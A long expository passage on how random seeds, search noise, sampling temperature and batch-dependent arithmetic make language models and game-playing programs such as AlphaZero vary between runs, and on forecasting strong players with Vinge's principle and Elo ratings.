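where *p* is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer and *c* the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On the tests they examined, κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. If chance agreement is 25 per cent, as it would be with four equally popular options, a κ of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5 per cent of the questions. A forecaster could therefore use one run to predict another's accuracy quite well, but would often be wrong about its answer to a particular question.

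Accuracy counts only the option that a network ranks highest. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full set of probabilities that different runs gave for the next token. They used five of the Pythia runs at each size and a sample of 4,662 tokens of text. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

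KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)]

where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that two runs give to token *s*. It is zero when the two agree completely and grows as they differ.

For about the first 16 training steps, every run gave nearly the same probability to every token. Up to about step 256, the runs grew more alike as they learned how common each token is in general. They then became much less alike until about step 2,000, as they began to use the preceding words. After that, they slowly grew more alike again. The networks' error fell throughout, so for a time the runs were all getting better at predicting text while becoming less alike. Runs of the larger networks grew alike again faster, while runs of the smallest ended training about as different from one another as they had begun.

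Fehlauer and colleagues also found that the runs agreed closely on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the runs differed more after training than before it. Someone who has studied one run can therefore predict fairly well where another will use prepositions, but not which unusual noun it will choose, and the nouns often contribute more to the meaning.

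Averaging the predictions of several runs also shows how much they differ. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models that differed only in their seeds and averaged the logarithms of their probabilities. Suppose two runs each give the correct next word a probability of 0.6, but one gives two wrong words 0.3 and 0.1 while the other gives them 0.1 and 0.3. Averaging the logarithms and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives the correct word about 0.63. The gain comes entirely from the disagreement about the wrong words, since averaging two identical runs would change nothing.

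Kim and colleagues found that, with 200 million tokens of training text, an average of three networks of 300 million weights had a lower loss than they estimated for a single network of unlimited size. Yet the loss of single networks varied little from seed to seed, and the estimate for the unlimited network, 3.43, moved by at most 0.02 across three seeds. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, brought most of the benefit to averaging that came from changing both. Either source of randomness is therefore enough to make runs differ in detail, and fixing one would not remove most of the variation.

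### When runs split into two groups

Even when the average score is steady, some training runs can learn a skill that others don't. Suppose that 80 per cent of runs master a task and score 95, while the other 20 per cent fail and score 5. The mean is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 5 = 77, but no run scores near 77. An 80 per cent chance of about 95 and a 20 per cent chance of about 5 would be a more accurate forecast than 77.

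Suppose that a network scores 95 if its training succeeds and 5 if it fails, and that the chance of success rises from 20 per cent at the smallest of four sizes to 40, 60 and 80 per cent at the larger ones. The mean score rises evenly, from 23 to 41, 59 and 77, but the most common score jumps from 5 to 95 between the second size and the third. Someone who trains only one network of each size will probably see a sudden jump too, but its position will depend on chance. There is a 12 per cent chance that the third network will succeed and the fourth, larger one will fail.

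According to Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, randomness in training accounts for many of the skills that seem to appear suddenly when language models reach a certain size. Some researchers had thought that a skill becomes learnable at a particular size, and others that harsh scoring made gradual progress look sudden. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add long numbers, using hundreds of random seeds. The networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers, so they could pass only by learning a method that also works on numbers longer than those in training.

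The smallest networks all failed. Once the networks had at least three layers, or enough width, their scores were mostly either high or low, with few in between. As size increased further, the share of runs that scored above 20 per cent rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. The most common score, however, jumped at a size well above the smallest at which some runs succeeded. In a similar counting task, scores plotted against size showed a sudden jump for one seed and a nearly straight line for another, although every network had the same training data and settings.

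The addition test counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right, which can turn small differences between runs into large ones. But the runs still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced this score with the largest error on any single token, which changes smoothly, so the scoring did not create the groups.

They then tested Qwen2.5, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training these models from scratch dozens of times would have cost too much, so they replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights and trained the whole network further. The training text mixed news articles with questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and they trained copies with 80 different random seeds for each mixture. When 5 per cent of the text was exam questions, most copies of the model with 500 million weights scored near zero,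 because they didn't produce valid answers. At 10 per cent, one group of copies still scored near zero, while the other scored at or above the 25 per cent that guessing would give. Above 20 per cent, all 80 scored around the guessing level or better.

This result is narrower than the paper's title might suggest. The copies started with most of their weights in common, and the groups differed mainly in whether they had relearned to answer in the required form, rather than in their knowledge of law or chemistry. Still, only the seed differed, and a system that never gives a valid answer is very different for a user from one that does.

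Seeds also matter when developers adapt a finished language model to a new purpose. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, an August 2026 preprint from the Greek company Sophea AI, Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe training models with 21 to 36 billion weights to reason in Greek. After weeks of comparing training recipes, they ran one recipe three times with different seeds. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent, and the 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest was larger than any of the effects they had been trying to explain. In the low-scoring run, 41 per cent of answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10 and 3 per cent in the others. All three runs still reasoned in Greek almost without exception, which was the main purpose of the training.

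Three runs are too few to show how often a bad run occurs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated from the spread of the scores that a fair test of their largest apparent improvement, 6.3 points, would need about 11 runs of each recipe, and that a test of a 3.2-point improvement would need about 40. They lacked the resources for either test, and concluded that a single score for each recipe could not show which was better.

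Gaps in the training data may explain why some skills depend so heavily on chance. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, a study from Meta, uses questions that require a chain of facts as an example. A two-step question might give one person's birth year, say that a second person was born in the same year, and ask for the second person's birth year. If the training data contain one-step and three-step questions but no two-step ones, a network may learn to answer the three-step questions only after very long training, and unpredictably. Allen-Zhu also reports that changing the starting weights or data order can move test accuracy by 2 to 4 per cent in models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, so a published improvement of 2 per cent at that scale may be due to chance.

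These splits are compatible with the steady averages that van der Wal and colleagues found, because a broad test combines many skills. If a test covered 100 skills, and each run had an independent 80 per cent chance of mastering each one, total scores would typically vary by only 4 percentage points between runs. With 10,000 skills, they would vary by 0.4 points. A language model's loss averages over even more material. Real skills are not fully independent, however. In the low-scoring Greek run, logic and instruction-following failed together.

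### Sudden learning and attention patterns

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates what changes inside a network when it acquires a skill. Language models contain parts called *attention heads*. For each token, a head gathers information from that token and the ones before it, in proportions that add up to 1. These proportions are the head's attention pattern.

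In one test, the text listed a series of numbers in which 9 followed 8, then repeated the series as far as 8, so the correct next token was 9. The researchers ran this test on versions saved during training from all ten Pythia runs at each size, to find when 9 first became the top choice. In some of the smaller networks, it never did. At 160 million and 410 million weights, it did in all ten runs, but at widely scattered times. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low for most of training and then rose sharply between one saved version and the next.

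To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues took the version from just before the jump and gave each head in turn the attention pattern it would have just after the jump. They then changed the 16 heads for which this helped most, all at once. The older version now gave the correct token most of the probability that the newer one did, though the rest of its weights had not changed. Before the jump, the important heads had spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one concentrated on the preceding token and another on the token to copy, and the network needed both. The researchers found similar jumps in three other tasks, including one that required working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

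The experiment shows that the missing attention patterns were holding the older version back, but it doesn't explain why one run finds them early and another never does. An artificial task in the same study suggests a reason. The network received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more. Each output bit was 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits were 1, and 0 otherwise. A network that has found only two of the three can do no better than guess, because the third is equally likely to reverse the answer or leave it unchanged. Gradient descent therefore gets very little guidance until the network attends to all three, and small random differences between runs can determine when that happens.

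The training curves fit this account. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the network learned the rule for an output bit. Networks trained with different random seeds learned the rules in different orders and at different times. When the researchers pushed the attention heads towards the right input bits from the start, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

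### The effect of size

Larger networks learned particular skills more reliably in most of these experiments. In the repetition test, they succeeded more often and, on average, earlier. Their predictions for ordinary text also became more alike towards the end of training. When trained on the mixture that split copies of the smaller Qwen2.5 model into two groups, all 80 copies of a model three times its size scored around the guessing level or better. This comparison is not quite fair, because Zhao and colleagues trained the larger model on its text five times and the smaller one only twice.

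Some differences between runs remained in larger models. Both outliers among the Pythia runs were of the largest size, and the Greek models that varied by 7.7 points had at least 50 times as many weights as any Pythia network in the study. Runs probably differ on tasks that a network can only just learn. A larger network masters the old tasks every time, but then has a new set of harder tasks at the edge of its ability. Nobody has publicly tested this on the largest commercial models, because a single training run is so expensive. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten models with 7 billion weights each, which is large for this kind of research but small by commercial standards. A developer who trains a very large model only once can't measure how typical its behavior is of models trained the same way.

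### Repeated runs of AlphaZero

In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns from the results of its own actions, as AlphaZero does. For the well-known paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Peter Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated running animal ten times with the same settings but different seeds, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two average curves were so far apart that a reader could have mistaken them for the results of two different algorithms. In 2021, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues studied a set of Atari video games on which researchers had been comparing methods using a few runs each. They found that some of the published conclusions changed substantially once they accounted for the variation between runs.

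AlphaZero's strength was much more repeatable. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018) that performance was similar in all their independent training runs. One probable reason is the large number of training games. Another is that the search can expose a bad move even when the network favours it, so an early mistake doesn't have to persist.

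The opening moves were less uniform. McGrath and colleagues compared four runs with different seeds on the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest chess openings, in which White brings out a bishop on the third move to put pressure on a black knight. Black usually replies by advancing a pawn to attack the bishop (written 3…a6) or by bringing out the other knight (3…Nf6, the Berlin defence). After a million training steps, the four networks gave Black's replies these probabilities:

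| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3…a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| 3…Nf6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| 3…Bc5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Two networks strongly favoured the pawn move as a reply, and the other two strongly favoured the knight move. According to McGrath and colleagues, there is no major difference between these moves in chess theory. The feedback in self-play would produce this result, since it can strengthen an accidental preference and the results of the games would not reverse it. The experiment can't confirm that explanation, because a new seed changed both the starting weights and the games at once.

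The differences were smaller on White's first move. An untrained network gives each of the 20 possible moves about the same probability, so its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is about log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. After training, the entropy in three of the runs was 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits, about the same as an even choice among seven or eight moves. McGrath and colleagues also traced how familiar chess ideas, such as threats to a piece, developed inside the network, and found much the same development in a second run.

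The table gives the network's probabilities before any tree search, which can change the final choice. Before a fifth run, someone who knew the code and had seen these results could expect a very strong player whose network favoured one of two replies to the Ruy Lopez, but would have little basis for saying which. After the run, they could find out by giving the network that position.

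## Randomness in play and in answering

A system's weights stop changing when training ends, but the system may still give different outputs for the same input. Programmers add some of this variation on purpose. AlphaZero draws its moves at random in training games, and most chatbots draw their words at random. Other variation comes from the way fast computers divide up their work, and it can persist even after a user turns off all the randomness they can control.

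### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero's tree search belongs to a family of methods called Monte Carlo tree search, after the casino. According to *Learning to Play*, the method dates from 2006 and upset the views of researchers who had grown up with minimax, because it sampled continuations at random and deliberately missed some. Early versions evaluated a position by playing semi-random moves from there to the end of the game. AlphaZero uses its network's value instead, so nothing in the search rule itself is random. At each position along a line, the search follows the move *a* with the highest score

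Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + N(a))

*Search-contempt* (Ameya Joshi, 2025) defines Q(a) as the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move a, P(a) as the network's probability for that move, N(a) as the number of times the search has tried it, and N as the total number of tries for all moves in that position. The number *c* controls how much the search explores.

Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations. It has tried move A 60 times, with an average value of 0.10, and the network gives A a probability of 50 per cent. A's score is 0.10 + 0.5 × 10/61, or about 0.18. Move B has an average value of 0.05 and a probability of 10 per cent, but the search has tried it only 5 times, so its score is 0.05 + 0.1 × 10/6, or about 0.22. The next simulation therefore tries B. If B continues to do worse, its score falls as its count rises, and the search goes back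 to A. Someone with the weights could work out every step, given enough time.

For training games, DeepMind added chance in two places. Before each search, the program changes the network's probability *p(a)* for each move in the current position to

P(a) = 0.75 p(a) + 0.25 η(a)

where the η(a) are random shares that add up to 1. AlphaZero inherited this mixture from AlphaGo Zero, the program that learned Go from self-play alone in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). The shares come from the Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of dividing a whole at random, which has a parameter that controls how unequal the shares are. Silver and colleagues set it to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, with smaller values for games that offer more moves. At these settings, a minority of the moves receive most of the noise.

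A move that the network rates at 1 per cent rises to 5.75 per cent if it happens to receive a fifth of the noise. The search will then probably try it several more times. If it leads to bad positions, its low average value makes the search favour other moves again, so the noise mostly affects which moves the search tries.

The other random step comes after the search. The program plays move *a* with probability

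π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ)

where τ is the temperature and the sum runs over all the legal moves. Suppose that the search has made 800 visits and divided them among three moves:

| Temperature | 600 visits | 150 visits | 50 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| 1 | 75% | 19% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 93.5% | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Small chances of choosing a move other than the top one add up over a game. If every search divided its visits this way, a player would choose its top move thirty times in a row in about one game in 5,600 at temperature 1, and in about 13 per cent of games at temperature 0.5.

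### Training games and match games

Joshi measured how quickly games diverge using Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. He had it play 100 games against itself at each of two temperature settings, with 1,000 visits for every move. He gives no exact temperatures because they changed during each game. At the higher setting, no two games were still identical by move 4. At the lower one, some games stayed identical for longer, but all were different by move 30. His ratios of decisive games to draws correspond to about 58 games in 100 with a winner at the higher setting and only about 5 at the lower. Someone forecasting a game at the lower setting could therefore have confidently predicted a draw without knowing the moves.

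Training needs the variety, since a network that saw the same game a million times would learn little about any other. But random moves include blunders, and the network learns from these too. Leela's developers had followed DeepMind's preprint and applied temperature to every move of their training games. Leela Chess Zero's *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018) describes a discrepancy they found when DeepMind published its final paper with pseudocode in December 2018. The paper's text still applied the randomness to all moves, but the pseudocode stopped it after each side's first 15 moves. The developers expected the change to improve Leela's endgames. Their program had been rating drawn positions too highly and playing as if its opponent would blunder, as its opponents in training often had. Anyone who relied on the paper's text would have misunderstood both the learning algorithm and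 the games.

In matches, the aim is normally to play the best move, and AlphaZero played the most-visited one. If both players were fully deterministic and always started from the usual position, a match of 100 games would contain only two different games, one for each choice of colours. The ten games that Silver and colleagues printed from the match with Stockfish are all different. In the two games where Stockfish had White, both sides made the same first six moves before Stockfish varied. In the other eight, AlphaZero opened with the queen's pawn six times and with a knight twice, even though the weights, the position and the rule for choosing were the same. Silver and colleagues don't explain why its openings varied.

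DeepMind later added variety deliberately. According to Leela Chess Zero, in a further set of games against Stockfish, AlphaZero chose its first 15 moves at random from those it valued within 1 per cent of the best. Surprisingly, its winning rate went up. To reproduce this way of choosing moves, Leela's developers combined the 1 per cent limit with a temperature of 10, which makes the choice among the remaining moves nearly even. "Evaluation mode" therefore doesn't guarantee determinism, and a forecaster has to check how the programmers set up the particular match.

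### Clocks and parallel search

A time limit can introduce variation without any random numbers. AlphaZero examined about 4.8 million positions in the minute it had for each move of the 2017 match. If the processor runs 1 per cent slower, perhaps because another program is also using it, the search examines 48,000 fewer. This rarely matters when one move is far ahead, but it can change which move the program plays when two have almost the same number of visits.

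Searching several lines at once has a similar effect. In AlphaGo Zero, the positions at the ends of these lines were queued, and the network evaluated them eight at a time. While a line was waiting, the program provisionally counted it as a loss so that the other searches would try different lines. Tiny differences in timing determined which lines were waiting at any moment, and so affected the counts and averages in the formula for the next choice. AlphaGo Zero also rotated or reflected each board at random before evaluating it, which makes no difference under the rules of Go but can change a network's output slightly. Silver and colleagues left this step out of AlphaZero because chess and shogi lack the same symmetry.

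Conventional programs have the same problem. Stockfish ran 64 threads, or parallel streams of work, which shared a table of positions they had already examined. A thread that reaches a position just after another has finished with it can reuse the result, but one that arrives slightly earlier has to do its own search, perhaps to a different depth. This difference in timing can lead to different evaluations and eventually to different moves.

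Timing alone could explain why AlphaZero varied its first move, although nobody outside DeepMind can confirm that it was the cause. A programmer can make a program play the same move in the same position every time by running the search on a single thread and stopping it after a fixed number of positions, but the program then loses most of its speed.

### Games in which good play must be random

A perfect chess player would not need to choose moves at random. Both sides see the whole board and move in turn, so in every position at least one move is as good as any random mixture of moves. In games where players move at the same time or hide information from each other, being predictable can make a player lose.

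In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program can play each of the three options with probability 1/3. If a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, an opponent who plays rock averages (1/3)(0) + (1/3)(−1) + (1/3)(+1) = 0. The average is also 0 for paper and for scissors, and therefore for any mixture or pattern of the three. Game theorists call a random rule like the program's a *mixed strategy*. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has a best mixed strategy for each side, with an average result that each can guarantee.

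Nobody can predict the program's next move correctly more than a third of the time. But the probability of each move is known exactly, and so is the average result. The average is so reliable because the individual moves are unpredictable. In about 95 per cent of 900-round matches, the program's wins and losses will differ by no more than 49, whoever the opponent is.

A player that departs from the best mixture gives its opponent a way to gain. If a program plays rock 40 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 30 per cent each, an opponent who always plays paper will on average win 40 rounds in 100 and lose 30, a gain of 0.1 a round. The program's *exploitability* is the most that a perfectly informed opponent could gain compared with the result of best play. For the even mixture it is zero, so an opponent gains nothing by reading the whole program.

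That holds only while the random draws stay secret. Anyone who learns the seed can calculate every draw. In 1999 a team at Reliable Software Technologies found that an online poker site seeded its card shuffles with the number of milliseconds since midnight. A day has 86.4 million milliseconds, so the site could produce at most that many different shuffles, out of about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders of a deck. The team could work out all the hidden cards by roughly matching the site's clock and comparing the cards they could see with the possible shuffles.

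Poker rewards random play, as bluffing shows. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and a player bets another 100 on the last round, with a hand that is either unbeatable or worthless. The opponent can fold, or pay 100 to see the hand. If one bet in three is a bluff, paying wins 200 chips a third of the time and loses 100 the rest of the time, so it averages zero, the same as folding. If half the bets are bluffs, the opponent gains 50 chips on average by paying. If none are, the opponent can fold every time, and the strong hands win only the 100 chips already in the pot.

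In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta computed a nearly perfect strategy for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Even an opponent who knew every probability in the strategy could win, on average, less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand) per hand more than perfect play would allow. This guarantee holds only for two players, because in larger games the way opponents play against each other can hurt another player, even unintentionally. It also covers only the long-run average, so luck with the cards still decides the result of a single evening. An observer who knows the whole strategy still can't tell whether the next bet is a bluff.

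### How language models draw words

A language model's sampling rule resembles AlphaZero's rule for choosing moves. The network gives each token *s* a score *z(s)*, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

p(s) = e^(z(s)/T) / Σ e^(z(t)/T)

T is the temperature. Changing it from 1 has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. AlphaZero does the same with visit counts. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes token probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent to about 78, 20 and 2 per cent. At temperature 0, the program takes the most probable token, which engineers call *greedy decoding*.

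*Stochastic CHAOS* (Tanmay Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes other common settings. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen total. With a total of 80 per cent, the third token in the example drops out and the others rise to 67 and 33 per cent. Developers use these rules because greedy decoding tends to produce dull, repetitive text, while unrestricted sampling sometimes picks a bizarre word. Sampling can also improve accuracy. On mathematical problems, drawing several solutions and taking the most common answer often works better than relying on one.

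Because of this randomness, even someone who knows every probability can't predict a long reply exactly. If the most probable token has a 90 per cent chance at each step, the chance that a 100-token reply contains only top tokens is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Fixing the seed makes the draws repeat, and setting the temperature to 0 removes them. Users who did either expected identical replies but often got different ones.

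### Why temperature zero still varies

As in training, the unpredictability begins with rounding, which can make the result of a sum depend on how the sum is split up. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000. The same happens with each further 4, so the answer is 1000. If it splits the job between two processors, one adds 1000 and 4 to get 1000, and the other adds 4 and 4 to get 8. The total is then 1008, which rounds to 1010. Real computers keep more digits than this, but not always many more. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format popular for language models, the next number above 1 is 1.0078.

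A network's calculations are full of long sums, and engineers call adding up many numbers to get one a *reduction*. Training results vary because the order of addition depends on which processor finishes first, but producing a reply normally uses no operation in which this happens. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He and others at Thinking Machines published in September 2025, shows that processor timing is not why replies vary, although it is a popular explanation. Multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most language models, gave results that were identical to the last bit.

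The order does depend on how many requests the server handles together. To save time, a server groups requests from different users into a *batch*. When the batch is large, each GPU core can compute a whole sum from start to finish. When the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then adds the parts, as in the example with two processors. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers in a large batch and a small one. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, which a user can neither see nor control.

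A server that processes requests in batches can still be deterministic, in that the same batch always produces the same answers. But a user controls only one request in the batch, so the same question may get different answers.

Most of these numerical differences are too small to change a word, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent in one run. In another, it gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. Greedy decoding chose a different word in each run, so the model continued from different text.

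The remedy is to make every sum *batch-invariant*, so that its order of addition stays the same whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines rewrote three kinds of operation to do this. The hardest was attention, whose sums run over all the preceding tokens. Ordinary software might divide 1,000 tokens into four groups of 250, or into more or fewer groups, depending on how busy the chip is. The new version fixes the size of the groups and lets their number vary. With a size of 256, for example, 1,000 tokens always form three full groups and one of 232, so they are added in the same order each time.

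### How much the replies vary

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. Each reply was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With the batch-invariant software, all 1,000 replies were the same.

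A forecaster who had seen all the ordinary replies could predict token 103 correctly 99.2 per cent of the time, but their best guess at a complete reply would be right only 7.8 per cent of the time. The first split, between Queens and New York City as the birthplace, changed the wording but not the facts, since Queens is part of New York City. This was one prompt and one model, and replies to other questions may diverge earlier or in ways that matter more.

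Determinism also slowed the system. In a separate test on a much smaller model, generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Thinking Machines had not put much effort into speed, so later versions may well narrow the gap.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether the differences affect how often models answer correctly. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on mathematics and programming tests, using greedy decoding in 12 hardware settings combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The worst case was a model that writes out long chains of reasoning. On 30 problems from a 2024 school mathematics competition, its accuracy in bfloat16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 settings, about the same as if a coin toss had decided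 whether each answer was right. Its solutions to the same problem typically varied in length by thousands of tokens.

Each problem on the 30-problem test is worth 3.3 points. On a test of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 1 point, although more than 90 per cent of its solutions differed somewhere between settings. The errors largely cancel out in a longer test, much as they did between the training runs of the Pythia models. Models that answer without long reasoning varied less, with standard deviations of about 2 points on the 30 competition problems, because their shorter replies leave fewer places for a near-tie.

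Calculating with 32-bit numbers removed most of the variation. Only 2.2 per cent of the reasoning model's solutions differed on the test of 500 problems, and its accuracy on the 30 competition problems was the same in all 12 settings. Full 32-bit calculation needs about twice the memory and time, so Yuan and colleagues also tried storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 just before use. Fewer than 3.4 per cent of solutions diverged, and the system needed 34 per cent less memory than the full 32-bit version.

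Yuan and colleagues attribute the differences to the scheduling of parallel threads, an explanation that Thinking Machines rejects. Their measurements don't show which explanation is right, because changing the batch size or the number of GPUs changes the order of addition even when nothing is random. The two groups' remedies also differ. Using more digits makes the rounding errors so small that they seldom reverse a near-tie. Fixing the order of addition makes the errors identical every time, but only on the same hardware and software, since another type of GPU may calculate the sums differently.

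A company can also change the model behind a service without changing its name. According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI lets developers set a seed and returns a "fingerprint" that helps them notice changes to the system, but it promises only that replies will be mostly consistent. Agents can vary further because web pages and other tools may return something new each time.

### The argument against deterministic answers

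Joshi and colleagues object to making determinism the normal goal. They argue that a language model assigns probabilities to a range of possible replies, and that a single fixed reply hides most of that range. They distinguish three standards: bitwise determinism, in which every run gives exactly the same output; distributional reproducibility, in which each kind of reply keeps the same frequency; and semantic stability, in which only the meaning or final answer must stay the same. They think most users need stable frequencies and meanings more than identical text.

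Their strongest point is that greedy decoding can hide rare failures. Suppose that a model gives a dangerous reply to a certain prompt 1 per cent of the time when it samples. Greedy decoding may never show this reply, however often the test is repeated, while sampling 300 times would show it at least once with a probability of about 95 per cent. If the public service samples its replies, a clean greedy test is therefore a poor guide to what users will see. Determinism can also help an attacker, because a prompt that once produced a forbidden reply will produce it every time.

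Joshi and colleagues tested 17 models on four tasks from GLUE, an older collection of language tests. One task was to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. They reworded the test items in ways meant to preserve the correct answer, and compared a single greedy answer with the majority vote of ten samples at temperature 0.7. The majority vote usually kept more of the model's original accuracy. For Anthropic's Claude, it kept 85 to 91 per cent, depending on the task, while the greedy answer kept 79 to 82 per cent.

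This comparison gives one method ten answers and the other only one, so some of the advantage may come from voting. It also doesn't test the software that Thinking Machines proposed. With batch-invariant arithmetic, a developer can still sample ten replies using ten recorded seeds and later reproduce each one exactly. The argument is convincing against judging a model by one greedy reply, but much weaker against removing accidental numerical differences. Joshi and colleagues themselves accept deterministic modes for debugging, checking that an update has broken nothing, and some kinds of training.

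### What repeatability provides

An engineer who can repeat a failure exactly can change one thing at a time until it disappears. If the failure can't be repeated, it might disappear after a change that did nothing to fix it. An investigator can also rerun a recorded request to check whether a system produced a disputed reply, if someone has kept the weights, the software, the settings and the seed.

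Repeatability helps with training too. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates a language model's replies while another adjusts the model's weights. If their arithmetic differs, the second program calculates slightly different probabilities for the replies than the first used to draw them. In a Thinking Machines experiment on mathematical problems, training without a correction for this mismatch collapsed partway through. When both programs produced identical numbers, training went smoothly without the correction.

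None of this makes it possible to predict how the system will respond to a new input. A stored copy of yesterday's reply predicts today's reply to the same prompt, but not the reply to a reworded one. Claude's greedy answers in the GLUE tests lost about a fifth of their accuracy when the questions were reworded, although some of the rewritten questions were deliberately confusing and a few may have changed the correct answer by mistake. With one thread, a fixed number of simulations and no noise, AlphaZero would repeat any chess game move for move against an opponent who also repeated their moves. If the opponent tried something new on move 12, someone would still have to run the search to find out AlphaZero's reply.

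## Predicting a player stronger than oneself

Running AlphaZero's search is one way to find out its reply on move 12. A grandmaster might instead look for the best move and predict that AlphaZero will play it, which is quicker. This prediction is correct whenever both choose the same move. If it were correct in every position, the grandmaster would be as good at chess as AlphaZero.

### Vinge's principle

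Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, observed that authors can't work out what a character more intelligent than themselves would do. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI, applies the idea to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have known all its moves. To write a program that plays better than any human, they had to give up the ability to predict its exact moves.

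The principle applies only to games too complicated to play perfectly. In noughts and crosses, a person who has memorised the table of best moves can play as well as any program. The principle also depends on the relative strength of the two players, whereas undecidability and irreducibility limit every predictor, however skilled.

Deep Blue's programmers still knew that it would pick moves that led towards a win, and they had good reason to expect it to beat nearly everyone. As people become more confident that a chess program is strong, they become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. Arbital calls this combination *Vingean uncertainty*.

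An observer can forecast the result of a game better than the moves that produce it. Suppose that the observer of a strong chess program sees three plausible moves in every position and gives them probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and that the third always looks like a blunder. Now replace the program with a machine that draws its moves at random with exactly these probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move stays the same, but the forecast of the result changes. Over 40 moves, the machine will make about four apparent blunders, most of them real, so the observer expects it to lose. When the strong program plays the third move, the observer has reason to think that the move is better than it looked. Someone who could work out every consequence of every move could derive the result from the moves and would not need to reason this way.

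### Elo ratings

Chess players forecast results with a rating system named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If A's rating is 400 points higher, the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91. With an 800-point advantage it is 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99. After each game, a player's rating rises if they scored more than the formula predicted and falls if they scored less. The ratings therefore summarise past results and contain no information about moves or code.

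AlphaZero scored 64 points out of 100 against Stockfish, with 28 wins and 72 draws, which corresponds to a gap of about 100 rating points. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a study of language models and chess, cites April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero. With these ratings, the Elo formula gives Stockfish an expected score of 0.77 per game against Leela. Over 100 games, that could mean 54 wins and 46 draws, or 77 wins and 23 losses, so the result of a single game is uncertain when the players are this close.

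When two players' ratings are far apart, there is little uncertainty about who will win. According to *PAWN* (2026), a study of how neural networks value chess pieces, the original Stockfish was rated about 2747, and its descendant Stockfish 18 is rated 3692. Someone who has never played chess can use the formula to calculate the expected result from these ratings. Over 100 games, the older program's expected score is 0.43 points, less than the half point for a single draw, so it would probably win none.

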